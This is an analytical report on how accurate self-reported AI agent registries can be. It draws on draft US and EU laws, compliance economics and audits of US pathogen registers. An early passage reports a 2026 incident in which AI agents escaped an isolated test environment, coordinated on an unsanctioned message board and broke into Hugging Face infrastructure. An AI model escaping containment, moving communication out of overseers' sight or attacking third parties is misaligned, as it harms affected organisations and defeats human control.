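# How accurate self-reported registries of AI agents can be

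## What agent registries ask operators to report, and what accuracy means

An AI agent registry is a list of the AI agents in use and of the people or organisations responsible for them. Lawmakers, researchers and software companies have proposed or built several, and most rely on self-reporting by operators, the companies and individuals who run the agents. Nobody has yet audited a mandatory register of AI agents, so it is still unclear how accurate these lists can be. The best evidence comes from older registers that also depend on self-reporting, especially those for dangerous pathogens and chemicals. Researchers have also begun to count the errors in AI registers and in public directories of agent tools.

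AI agents differ from chatbots in that they "do, not just propose", as the Tech Policy Press commentary *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* puts it. An agent receives a goal, plans the steps, and uses tools such as a web browser or an email account with little human direction. *AI AGENT Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, lists research assistance, cybersecurity, software development, email management and customer support among the current uses. Definitions differ on borderline cases. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) counts any system that selects and takes actions towards a goal without a human approving each one, including drones, robots, copies that an agent makes of itself, and groups of agents acting together. Under this definition, a team of ten agents could count as ten agents, or as eleven if the team is an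 agent too.

Lawyers want a registry of agents so that they can assign liability. Werbach (2026) points out in *Agents, Inc* that agents can already enter into contracts, move money and deal with third parties, and the law cannot be applied to them unless someone can identify the responsible party, trace what caused a harm and establish who gave the agent its authority. Blycha and colleagues add that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

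People who defend computer networks have a more practical reason. Most organisations cannot reliably tell how many unauthorised agents are running in their systems, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Employees switch agents on, and vendors build them into software the organisation has already bought. Blycha and colleagues also believe that unapproved agents now operate in most organisations, often without the directors' knowledge. Both sources advocate some kind of list and neither gives a count, so the claim is plausible but unmeasured.

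An attack in July 2026 drew political attention to agent registries. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that a swarm of autonomous agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's (2026) summary of a follow-up investigation by the evaluation group METR, more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them carried out the attack. The sponsors of two bills in the US Congress cite the incident.

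### Who would fill in what

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced it on 21 July as Senate bill 5051, whose full title is *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*. This bill is only a proposal and was referred to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It mainly aims to increase competition by requiring large online platforms to let a user's chosen agent shop, post or change account settings for them. According to the announcement from Warner's office, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), the bill would also create a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

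The June draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* covers "custodial user agents", which are software agents that a user expressly authorises to act for them on a platform with more than 50 million US customers. The company behind the agent would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use the platform's interface. The FTC could accept self-attestation, meaning the company's own declaration, and the FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. A platform could turn away any agent whose provider had not registered, which would give providers a commercial reason to sign up. The FTC could also remove a provider from the register for breaking its duties to users.

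The senator's office describes a registry of agents, but the draft requires providers to register, so a company with one agent and a company with ten thousand would each file one registration. The registration clause lists no fields for an agent's underlying model, tools or permissions, and leaves the terms to the FTC. Customer service bots and agents that write code inside a company would normally not be covered, because they don't act for a user on a large platform. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill as introduced also doesn't address an agent that takes over the user's own browser and appears to the platform as the user. Such an agent could do the same shopping without being registered. The draft does count a person who runs an agent only for themselves as a provider, and hobbyists are probably the least likely to hear that they have to register.

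New York has gone further and passed a law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), but it registers companies that train very large AI models rather than AI agents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer also had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies that only use, deploy or host other people's models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers, so the law does not apply to most firms that run AI agents.

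The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires large frontier developers to file a statement giving their business names, addresses, major owners and three contact people. The responsible state office may require more, but the statute itself does not require a list of agents or even of models. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model passes to someone else. Failing to file or to correct false information can cost $1,000 a day. The office publishes the names of developers that have filed. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, as Chip Dispatch reported in *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and developers have until 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, to file. A week after the portal opened, the state attorney general announced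 a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The registry's completeness should be fairly easy to check, because few companies are large enough to qualify and the regulator could list most of them unaided.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in September 2026, is also only a proposal. It would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on how organisations can find and control the agents on their own systems. The guidance would call for a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents" (quoted in Axios, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations, though federal agencies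 and their contractors would come under pressure to meet them. The sponsors describe no central list and no duty to send the inventory to anyone, so the Act would produce many private lists instead of one public list. It has the widest scope of the American designs because it aims to cover every agent on a network, including those that outsiders put there, so an organisation would have to search for agents instead of declaring only the ones it remembers.

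The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, creates a public database of high-risk AI systems. High-risk mainly means uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, policing and border control. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must register it before putting it on the market and keep the entry up to date. An entry includes the provider's identity, the system's purpose, and whether it is still on the market. Public authorities that use such a system must also register their use, but private companies that use one generally need not. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see, and critical infrastructure systems go on national registers.

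The EU database covers systems based on their purpose, regardless of their autonomy, so an agent that screens job applicants belongs in it, but one with full access to a company's servers may not. The AI Act as passed also requires providers to register a system from the listed areas when they have decided that it is not high-risk, so that others can see the decision. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them and dropping the entries for self-declared exemptions. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed uses, so a full set of entries is unlikely before the end of 2027.

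Two academic proposals come closer to a register of agents themselves. Werbach suggests three tiers. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would make it a recognised legal object with set attributes and give those who sign up legal protections, including limited liability. Full registration would require the operator to post a bond and adopt a contract for settling disputes. Werbach models this on company registers and securities identifiers, and wants the benefits to attract operators without a government mandate. The benefits may attract companies that fear lawsuits, but they offer little to an operator who would rather stay unidentified. Blycha and colleagues propose registering each AI system as a legal object tied to one or more identified legal persons, and checking its authority as it acts. No legislature has adopted either scheme.

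Software companies already run directories, mainly so that agents and their users can find services. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five designs. The MCP Registry lists servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A publisher logs in through the code-hosting site GitHub, proves control of any web domain it publishes under, and uploads a description. The registry stores the description but does not host or scan the code. Agent Cards, part of the Agent2Agent protocol, need no central list because each agent's host posts a file about the agent's skills at a standard web address. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is a managed directory in which a company controls its own agents. The other two, AGNTCY and NANDA, add cryptographic signatures.

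No law requires anyone to appear in these directories, so they hold whatever their publishers want others to find. Their checks also don't establish accuracy, because a signature can show who filed an entry and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the entry was true.

### Coverage, correctness and currency

"Accuracy" can refer to three properties of a registry. Coverage is the share of agents that should be registered that actually are. Correctness is the share of entries that were true when the operator filed them. Currency is the share of those correct entries that are still true.

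The three multiply. Take an imaginary country with 1,000 agents that ought to be on its register. Operators have registered 600, so coverage is 60%. Of the 600 entries, 90% were correct when filed, which makes 540. Of the 540, 80% are still current, which makes 432. In one line:

1,000 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 432

The register accurately describes 43.2% of the country's agents, even though each of the three shares is at least 60%. Multiplying the shares does not require the three kinds of error to be independent. Each share applies only to what remained after the previous step, so the intermediate totals cancel (600/1,000 × 540/600 × 432/540 = 432/1,000).

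Dividing entries by agents measures coverage only if each entry stands for one agent that exists. Registers tend to collect duplicates and entries for things that no longer exist, which inflate the result if nobody removes them. Suppose a register has 600 entries, 1,000 agents exist, and 100 of the entries describe agents that their operators have since deleted. The calculation gives 60%, but only 500 of the existing agents are on the list, so true coverage is 50%.

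The result also depends on what counts as one agent, so a coverage figure means little unless the register's rules define this. New York's list will have a single line for OpenAI, however many agents the company runs. Under the June draft of the AI AGENT Act, the swarm that attacked Hugging Face would not have been recorded at all, because those agents were not acting for a user on a platform. A Stop Rogue-style inventory kept by OpenAI might have needed more than 1,200 lines.

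Coverage is the hardest of the three to measure. An auditor can test correctness by comparing a random sample of entries with the agents they describe, and can test currency by checking again later. Both tests start from the register's entries, but coverage also depends on the agents missing from the register, and nobody has a list of those. In the example, an auditor who checked all 600 entries would find 72% of them accurate and up to date whether the country had 1,000 agents or 2,000. With 2,000, however, the register would accurately describe only 21.6% of the country's agents. Measuring coverage therefore requires a second source that does not depend on operators' reports. Operators may be unable to identify the missing agents themselves, because an organisation cannot report an agent it does not know is on its network.

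### Why pathogens and chemicals are the comparison

Several governments have kept self-reported registers of dangerous things for decades. In the United States, laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins must register with the federal government, and many industrial plants report their releases of toxic chemicals every year. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare any chemical weapons stocks and certain chemical plants to an international body, which sends inspectors.

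These registers resemble the proposed agent registries in ways that matter for accuracy. Both cover things that can do serious harm and can change location, since a vial fits in a pocket and an agent can move to another server. Many separate operators hold these things, and each knows far more about its own holdings than the government does. Auditors and inspectors have also long been able to compare the registers with what operators actually hold, and have published their findings.

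The comparison is weakest on speed. A laboratory needs equipment, trained staff and usually days to grow more of a pathogen from one sample, but an operator can copy, change or delete an agent in seconds. A new model or permission can make an entry out of date the same afternoon, so a two-year renewal like New York's, which may be adequate for a company's address, would be far too slow for a description of what an agent can do. Laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens also usually have safety officers whose job includes the paperwork, whereas anyone with a laptop can run an agent, and someone whose agent sorts email has little reason to suspect that a register exists. A register of agents would therefore probably have lower coverage and currency than the older registers.

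Missing agents could, however, be easier to find than missing vials, because a vial in a freezer leaves no record unless somebody writes one. An agent that relies on a commercial AI model sends its requests through the model company's servers, and many agents also run on rented machines, so companies other than the operator may hold logs of their activity. Those companies would have to share their logs, and the advantage would not apply where an operator runs an open model on its own hardware.

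## Why an operator might not report: the theory of self-reporting

Economists usually treat a reporting duty as a cost that a firm can either pay or risk a fine by avoiding. The approach goes back to a 1968 article on crime and punishment by the economist Gary Becker. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of the research that followed, gives the basic rule: a firm complies if doing so costs no more than the chance of an inspection multiplied by the fine. Applied to a register, the rule is:

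register if: cost of registering ≤ chance of detection × fine

Suppose registering an agent costs an operator $20,000, counting staff time, legal advice and the value of any business secrets in the entry, and the fine for an unregistered agent is $100,000. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected fine is $5,000, and an operator who weighs only money will not register. The expected fine would equal the cost of registering if the chance of detection were 20%. The government could also make them equal by raising the fine to $400,000 and leaving the chance at 5%.

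Registering costs some operators more than others, so coverage rises gradually as the chance of detection increases. At a 10% chance, only operators who can register for $10,000 or less will do so. If they make up a quarter of all operators, coverage is 25%.

Fines are also limited, because legislatures cap them and no company can pay more than it owns. Heyes cites evidence that some large US companies put their most environmentally risky work into subsidiaries with few assets, and an agent operator could probably do the same cheaply. At New York's rate of $1,000 a day, a developer would have to be 100 days late to owe the $100,000 in the example. Stansbury (2021), writing about US wage law in *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA*, argues that where penalties are small, only a very high chance of detection will deter anyone. Officials found nearly 3,000 wilful violations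 of that law between 2005 and 2016, and prosecutors won 10 criminal convictions.

### Lower penalties for those who come forward

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied rules that let offenders confess in return for a smaller penalty. Someone who has already broken a rule will report it if the reduced penalty is no more than the chance of detection times the full fine. If the chance is 20% and the fine is $100,000, a guaranteed penalty of $20,000 or slightly less is low enough to get them to report. Offenders expect to lose about $20,000 either way, so the discount does not make breaking the rule more attractive.

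Self-reporting lets an inspector make fewer visits without lowering the chance of catching a firm that stays silent. If 300 of 1,000 firms have broken the rule and the inspector checks 20% of all firms, that takes 200 visits. If those 300 report themselves, checking 20% of the remaining 700 takes only 140.

Kaplow and Shavell then allowed for offences of different seriousness. In the best scheme, the inspector most often checks people who report nothing, less often those who admit to something serious, and never those who admit to the worst offence. Liars who are caught pay the maximum penalty. An agency using this scheme would concentrate its checks on operators who declare no agents, or only harmless ones. In practice, lying can carry a smaller penalty than the offence itself. Harford (1987) notes that US air and water pollution laws of the 1970s allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day for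 exceeding a limit, but only up to $10,000 for falsifying the records.

A discount that is too generous can encourage the offence. If confessing cost $5,000 in the example, offenders would still report, but the offence would cost them $5,000 instead of $20,000, so more firms would commit it. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) argue in *Profitable Misconduct* that common discounts for companies that report themselves can increase social harm in this way. The risk is smaller for a register, because running an unregistered agent is often harmless in itself, and a discount for late registration would mostly forgive missing paperwork. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems for AI incidents may work better with safe harbours, which give people who report some legal protection.

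### Why inspectors and operators are both unpredictable

The reporting rule takes the chance of detection as given, but an inspector also reacts to what operators do. If the inspector checks everyone, every operator registers, and the inspector could save money by stopping because the checks find nothing. If the inspector never checks, nobody registers, and checking becomes worthwhile again. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice without giving the other a reason to change, so both randomise. Game theorists call this an inspection game and have applied it to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion (von Stengel, 2014, *Recursive Inspection Games*).

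Suppose a check costs the inspector $5,000 and finding an unregistered agent is worth $50,000 to the public. The inspector checks 20% of operators, which makes registering and not registering equally costly for them. Ten per cent of operators stay unregistered, which makes checking just worthwhile, because 10% of $50,000 is $5,000. If the fine doubles from $100,000 to $200,000, the inspector needs to check only 10% of operators, but the share who stay unregistered is still 10%. The higher fine saves inspection costs without improving coverage, but only because the inspector cuts back. If an agency with a fixed budget keeps checking at the same rate, higher fines should improve coverage.

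The timing of inspections also matters. In a game devised by the mathematician Melvin Dresher, the inspector has fewer inspections than periods, and the operator can count the inspections as they happen. Suppose there are two years and one inspection, and the operator would lose as much from getting caught as it would gain from evading. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should inspect in the first year with a probability of only one third, because using the inspection then lets the operator break the rule safely in the second year, while saving it protects the second year completely.

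The inspector does better still by announcing the odds of an inspection and sticking to them. Von Stengel shows that the operator then obeys as long as any inspections remain. In the two-year example, the probability that the operator breaks the rule at some point falls from 5/9 to 1/3. An agency could apply this to a register by publishing the percentage of operators it will check each year and choosing them at random.

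### Harrington's puzzle

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington pointed out that many firms seem to obey environmental rules when the reporting rule predicts they would not. Heyes reports that in an average year Connecticut recorded 800 violations and imposed penalties for 21 of them, averaging $221, which is less than $6 per known violation. Firms still appeared to comply most of the time.

Harrington's own explanation is that regulators take a firm's past compliance into account. Suppose an agency keeps two lists, one of trusted firms that it rarely checks and one of suspects that it checks often and fines heavily. A trusted firm that breaks a rule becomes a suspect, and a suspect that passes a check may become trusted again. Suspects then have two reasons to comply, avoiding the fine and the chance of returning to the trusted list.

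Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested this on 114 students playing for money. In one version, complying cost 200 experimental dollars. Suspects had a 50% chance of being checked and were fined 300 if caught breaking the rule, so the expected fine was 150, less than the cost of complying. But a suspect who passed a check had a 90% chance of returning to the trusted list. The best strategy was to break the rule while on the trusted list and comply while on the suspect list. The students complied 11% of the time on the trusted list and 63% on the suspect list, compared with predictions of 0% and 100%. Using past behaviour therefore gave the agency some extra leverage, though less than the theory predicts.

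Heyes and Rickman (1999) suggest in *Regulatory Dealing* that agencies overlook violations of one rule in return for obedience to another. Suppose a firm must follow two rules, each costing 15 to obey, and the maximum fine is 10 per rule. Even if it is certain to get caught, it will break both and pay 20 in fines rather than spend 30 obeying them. If the agency ignores one violation as long as the firm obeys the other rule, the firm spends 15 and breaks only one. Such deals could leave registers incomplete, because missing paperwork is an obvious violation to overlook in an otherwise careful firm.

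Harrington's puzzle may also be smaller than it looks. Heyes warns that agencies usually count a firm as compliant until they prove otherwise, and cites a 1979 estimate by the US General Accounting Office that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. In Norwegian enforcement data, minor violations were common and rarely punished, while serious ones were less common and carried a credible threat of harsh punishment, which fits the ordinary theory fairly well. Nyborg and Telle (2006) conclude in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* that the puzzle is a hypothesis, not an established fact. Expecting good coverage from an agent registry with low fines and few checks would therefore be risky.

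### What the reporting rule misses

Some people report because they think they should. Heyes notes that estimates of how reporting responds to enforcement usually imply some reporting even with no enforcement. Threats can weaken this motive, according to research cited in *Certainty of Punishment*. In those studies, explicit threats and coercive enforcement reduced compliance.

Firms can also make themselves harder to inspect. In Heyes's 1993 model, more frequent inspections push firms towards equipment that is harder to check, which can increase pollution. More thorough inspections have the opposite effect. An agent operator could respond to frequent checks by moving from a commercial AI model, whose provider keeps logs, to an open model on its own machines.

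Other operators may prefer not to know about their own violations. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses the case of the Coors Brewing Company to show how ordinary fines can discourage firms from looking. Coors carried out a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. State officials would never have found the problem themselves, but they then sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's disclosure.

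The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose a company suspects that its staff are running an unregistered agent. If it does nothing, the regulator has a 5% chance of finding out, and the expected fine is $5,000. If it scans its network, the written results raise that chance to 30%, so it must either register the agent for $20,000 or face an expected fine of $30,000. The company is better off not scanning, even if the scan is free. The inventories proposed in the Stop Rogue AI Act would create this kind of written record.

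Pfaff and Sanchirico's solution is to fine firms more if they did not investigate, but regulators often cannot tell which firms did. The US Environmental Protection Agency instead rewards disclosure. Under its 1995 policy, it waives the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation if the firm meets conditions that include finding the problem through systematic audits, disclosing it within 10 days and correcting it within 60.

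### Four causes of under-reporting

Kaplow and Shavell give reasons why people might not report even under a good scheme. Some underestimate the penalty or the risk, some know they are unlikely to be caught, and some do not realise that they have something to report, such as a firm that does not know a chemical it uses is regulated. For registers, it helps to separate four causes of non-reporting, because each produces a different pattern of errors.

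| Why the entry is wrong or missing | Errors to expect | Effect of a higher fine |
|---|---|---|
| The operator did not know of the agent or the duty | Whole entries missing, mostly from small operators | Almost none, and it may discourage searching |
| The operator misread the definition | Errors in both directions, mostly in borderline cases | Small; clearer wording helps more |
| The operator let the record go out of date | Deleted agents still listed and new ones missing, more so as time passes | Some, if the operator remembers the duty |
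| The operator concealed the agent or its features | Errors that favour the operator, where checks are unlikely | Large, once the expected fine exceeds the cost of registering |

An auditor can use the direction of the errors as a first test of their cause. Suppose checks on 100 operators find 40 wrong counts of agents. If 20 operators declared too many and 20 too few, misreading is the most likely cause. If 38 of the 40 declared too few, ignorance or concealment is more likely, and the auditor should look at which agents are missing. An operator who has lost track will omit both ordinary and dangerous agents, while one who is hiding something will omit those that would cause trouble if reported.

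The pattern is less clear when registration brings benefits. The AI AGENT Act, for example, offers registrants platform access, which gives a dishonest provider a reason to register and exaggerate its safeguards. Vague definitions also make it hard to tell misreading from concealment, because an operator can pick the convenient reading and later call it a mistake.

Ignorance of a reporting duty can matter more than dishonesty. *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting* (Brehm and Hamilton, 1996) studied Minnesota facilities that should have reported in 1991 to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public US register of chemical releases. Factors linked to not knowing about the duty explained violations better than factors linked to evasion, and the violators tended to be small facilities handling small amounts of chemicals. This evidence is indirect, since small facilities may also expect less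 attention from inspectors. If the finding carries over to agents, telling small operators about the duty would add more registry entries than raising the fine.

### Would only honest operators register?

A common objection to registries is that criminals will not sign up, leaving a list of harmless agents. The reporting rule supports this objection. An operator whose agent earns $500,000 from fraud would lose that income by registering, so a $100,000 fine would not be enough to make the operator register, even if detection were certain.

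Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20% of people obey any rule, 5% try to evade it, and the other 75% obey as long as they expect the 5% to get caught. If so, a register could cover most operators while missing the worst ones. However, *Building Better Compliance* points out that Bowles's figures were not based on systematic research.

Supporters of registries reply that failing to register is easier to prove than harm. To convict someone of using an agent to commit fraud, a prosecutor must show who deceived whom and that the operator intended it. To prove non-registration, the prosecutor need only show that the agent was running, the defendant was responsible for it, and it was not on the list. Officials can also act before the agent has harmed anyone.

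A nearly complete register would also help investigators because unlisted agents would stand out. Suppose there are 1,000 agents, 10 of them malicious and unregistered. If 60% of the harmless agents are registered, 396 harmless agents are not, so only about 2% of unregistered agents are malicious. If 99% of the harmless agents are registered, about half of the unregistered ones are malicious. An agent's absence from the register is therefore useful evidence only when honest operators register nearly all their agents.

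The reply fails if investigators cannot identify the operator, since they have nobody to charge. OpenAI came forward after the Hugging Face attack, but a criminal would not have. The reply is also weaker where the law punishes only wilful failure to report, because the prosecutor must prove that the operator knew of the duty. An operator who misread a vague definition of "agent" has a good defence, and an operator who pretends to have misread it can use the same one.

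Registration can also conflict with the right not to incriminate oneself. In January 1968, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Haynes v. United States* that this right was a full defence against prosecution for failing to register a firearm under the law of the time. It ruled similarly in *Marchetti v. United States* for gamblers, whose registration would have exposed them to prosecution for gambling. Congress rewrote the firearms law later that year. In the United States, this right protects individuals but not corporations, so it would mainly matter for people who run agents in their own name.

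Finally, a government can stop enforcing the duty to report. The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to report their true owners. It targeted people with a reason to hide, and the Federal Register's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022) describes criminals using anonymous companies for fraud, drug trafficking and tax evasion. Wilful failure to report could bring penalties of $500 a day and up to two years in prison, according to the law firm BCLP's *New Federal Anti-Crime Rule Requires Millions of Businesses to Report True Ownership*. Reporting began in January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce part of the law, according to the investigative journalism network ICIJ (2025). Later that month the Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN (2025), exempted domestic companies, so only foreign companies were still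 required to report.

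## Audits of pathogen registers

The Federal Select Agent Program is the US register of laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. "Select agent" is the legal term for an organism or toxin on the programme's list and is unrelated to AI agents. Government auditors have checked the programme repeatedly since 2002 and published many of the errors they found in its records.

### How the programme works

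Two agencies share the register. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), covers pathogens that threaten people. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture (USDA), covers those that threaten animals and crops. Laboratories holding pathogens that fall under both, such as anthrax bacteria, can register with either agency.

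Congress set up the first version of the US register in 1996, after someone obtained plague bacteria by mail order. At first, only laboratories that transferred listed pathogens had to register. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress required anyone who possessed or used them to register too. The list had 66 entries in March 2017, and 276 laboratories were registered in December 2016, according to *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

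A laboratory must name a responsible official, write security and safety plans, and submit everyone who will handle the pathogens to an FBI check. Inspectors visit before the agency issues a certificate, which lasts up to three years, and normally at least once more before renewal. The laboratory also needs approval before it adds a pathogen, a room or a person. Four forms supply most of the register's contents:

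- Form 1 is the application for registration. It lists the laboratory's rooms, its staff, its pathogens and the strain of each.
- Form 2 records a transfer. The laboratory that wants the pathogen and the laboratory that holds it both fill in parts of the form, an agency must approve it before the shipment leaves, and the receiver then reports what arrived.
- Form 3 reports a theft, loss or release, such as a spill that exposes workers.
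- Form 4 reports an identification. A hospital laboratory that finds a listed pathogen in a patient's sample need not register, but it must report the find and then destroy the sample or send it to a registered laboratory.

The sending and receiving laboratories both report a shipment on Form 2, so neither can hide it unless the other does too. The form does not reveal samples that a laboratory already owned or collected itself.

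### Universities and other laboratories, 2002 to 2005

Each department has an Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits its programmes. HHS OIG's *Summary Report on Select Agent Security at Universities* (2004) covers 11 universities that auditors visited mostly in 2002, before the stricter rules took effect. All 11 had inadequate procedures for inventories and records. Researchers generally did not record when vials entered or left storage, where shipments came from or went, or how many vials they held. The universities did not require anyone to count the vials. The auditors therefore could not tell whether the universities had obeyed the transfer rules.

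The auditors also found errors in the register. One researcher registered a pathogen without the university's knowledge and then took it off campus. Another received a pathogen from abroad without first registering it properly, and a third registered one pathogen incorrectly and left out others. The auditors thought formal procedures and training would have helped prevent these errors. The rules at the time did not explicitly require an inventory.

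New rules published in December 2002 required an inventory of listed pathogens and a log of everyone who entered a room containing them. HHS OIG's *Summary Report on Universities' Compliance With Select Agent Regulations* (2006) describes visits to 15 universities in 2004, 11 of which broke at least one rule. Three had incomplete inventories. At one of these, some entries were hard to decipher because of poor handwriting, jargon or shorthand. Another had nobody qualified to check its inventory safely, and the third did not count pathogens inside research equipment. Seven universities had gaps in their entry logs.

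The next round covered eight state, local, private and commercial laboratories, and all eight broke at least one rule. HHS OIG's *Summary Report on State, Local, Private, and Commercial Laboratories' Compliance* (2008) lists 19 areas of weakness. Five laboratories had faulty security plans, four had incomplete inventories or entry logs, four had poor training records, three had weak control over access, and three had incomplete emergency plans. One laboratory's only failing was in its training records. Only three of the eight had incomplete inventories, so the result is weaker evidence of an inaccurate register than it sounds. Two of those three recorded the initials of whoever moved a sample but kept no list matching initials to names. The third laboratory's records lacked the strain, quantity and storage location.

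These reviews mostly checked paperwork against the rules, and they cannot be used to calculate what percentage of entries was correct. The auditors of the eight laboratories read the inventory records for 27 pathogens and toxins and reported which records were incomplete, but they did not estimate how many vials were missing or what share of entries was false.

### Comparing two lists of holders

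Only one of these audits tested whether all holders had registered. The 2002 law required holders to send a notice of possession by October 2002 and a full application by March 2003, so APHIS could compare the two to find holders who sent the notice but never registered. USDA OIG's *Evaluation of the Implementation of the Select Agent or Toxin Regulations* (2005) found that the agency did not finish this comparison until 15 months after the registration deadline, and did so only because the auditors pressed for it.

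The branch responsible for plant diseases had 31 notices and 17 applications. Checking the difference revealed two unregistered holders of crop bacteria, while the other notices did not require registration. The animal branch had more than 2,000 notices and only 73 registrations. It needed CDC's database to match them by computer, but a security officer had classified the database as secret, and APHIS was not prepared to handle secret information. When the branch ran the comparison in 2004, it found two more possible unregistered holders. One laboratory had a Newcastle disease virus but did not know whether it was the exotic strain, which is on the list, or the domestic one, which is not. Initial tests did not detect the exotic strain. The other laboratory had eastern equine encephalitis virus, which it had not used for years. APHIS witnessed the destruction of the pathogens at the three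 confirmed holders.

If every registrant had also sent a notice, these figures imply that the plant branch had registered roughly 89% of the holders who should have been on its list (17 of 19), and the animal branch roughly 97% (at least 73 of 75). True coverage may have been lower, because holders who sent neither form would be on neither list. The comparison was still useful and would be easy to copy. An AI agent registry could ask operators for a one-line notice first and the full details some months later, then follow up with those who sent only the notice.

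The auditors blamed the agency, which had no single official in charge and no national database. They did not explain why the holders had failed to register. The cases of an old, unused virus and an unidentified strain suggest ignorance more than evasion.

### Errors that inspectors had missed

For its *Evaluation of the Implementation of the Select Agent or Toxin Regulations* (2006), USDA OIG visited 10 of the 75 laboratories registered with APHIS and found that none fully complied. At five of the 10, APHIS's list of people cleared to handle pathogens differed from the laboratory's own. At one laboratory, seven people on APHIS's list no longer had access, and the laboratory had evidence of reporting only one of them. In August 2004, APHIS acknowledged another laboratory's request to remove someone, but it still listed the person as cleared in November. That error was the agency's, since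 the laboratory had reported the change.

APHIS had inspected all 10 laboratories before the auditors arrived and had missed several problems. At one, the auditors found 62 vials and 15 tissue cultures of exotic Newcastle disease virus in a basement freezer with an ordinary padlock. The laboratory's security plan did not mention the room, which many people without clearance could enter. A researcher said the vials were awaiting destruction. An APHIS checklist from a few months earlier listed no problems with access, and nothing showed whether the inspectors had looked in the freezer. At another laboratory, a researcher reported that the inventory was two vials short and concluded this was probably a clerical error. The entry log for the period was missing, so the auditors could not check who had been in the room.

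By the next audit, APHIS had introduced a national database, inspection checklists and training for inspectors. USDA OIG's *Follow Up on APHIS’ Implementation of the Select Agent or Toxin Regulations* (2012) reviewed seven of 59 registered laboratories. At four of them, 11 people had worked with lapsed clearances for 14 to 478 days. APHIS had not noticed, partly because staff made mistakes typing the dates into the database by hand. The laboratories had not noticed because they were waiting for renewal notices that the agencies did not always send. Until May 2011, the programme's website had said that the agencies would send laboratories a list of people whose clearances needed renewal.

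APHIS had also let two organisations move pathogens into new buildings that were not yet on the register. One of the shipments contained anthrax and plague bacteria. The official who approved it did not consult the colleague responsible for the site, who had found 27 deficiencies in its security and emergency plans. The agency's procedure required staff to refuse any transfer to an unregistered receiver. A transfer form lets the regulator stop such a shipment only if staff act on it.

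### Failed inactivation, 2003 to 2015

Laboratories often kill a pathogen, a process called inactivation, so that colleagues can study it safely. A properly killed sample falls outside the programme's rules and can go to an unregistered laboratory without a transfer form. If inactivation fails, the receiver unknowingly has a live pathogen, and the register is missing a holder. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had been sending out anthrax that it had failed to kill for 12 years.

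Congress asked GAO how often such failures happened. The programme counted 10 incidents from 2003 through 2015, but GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) identified 11 more. The programme had therefore counted at most 48% of the incidents, and GAO concluded that the true total was unknown.

A key reason was that the programme's reporting form had no field for incomplete inactivation, so an incident could be reported as a release and nobody could later identify it as a failure to kill the sample. Official definitions of inactivation were also inconsistent, guidance was thin, and laboratories disagreed about what counted as a validated method. Of the four causes, this is closest to misreading the definition, although the people who wrote the form and the guidance were more at fault than the laboratories.

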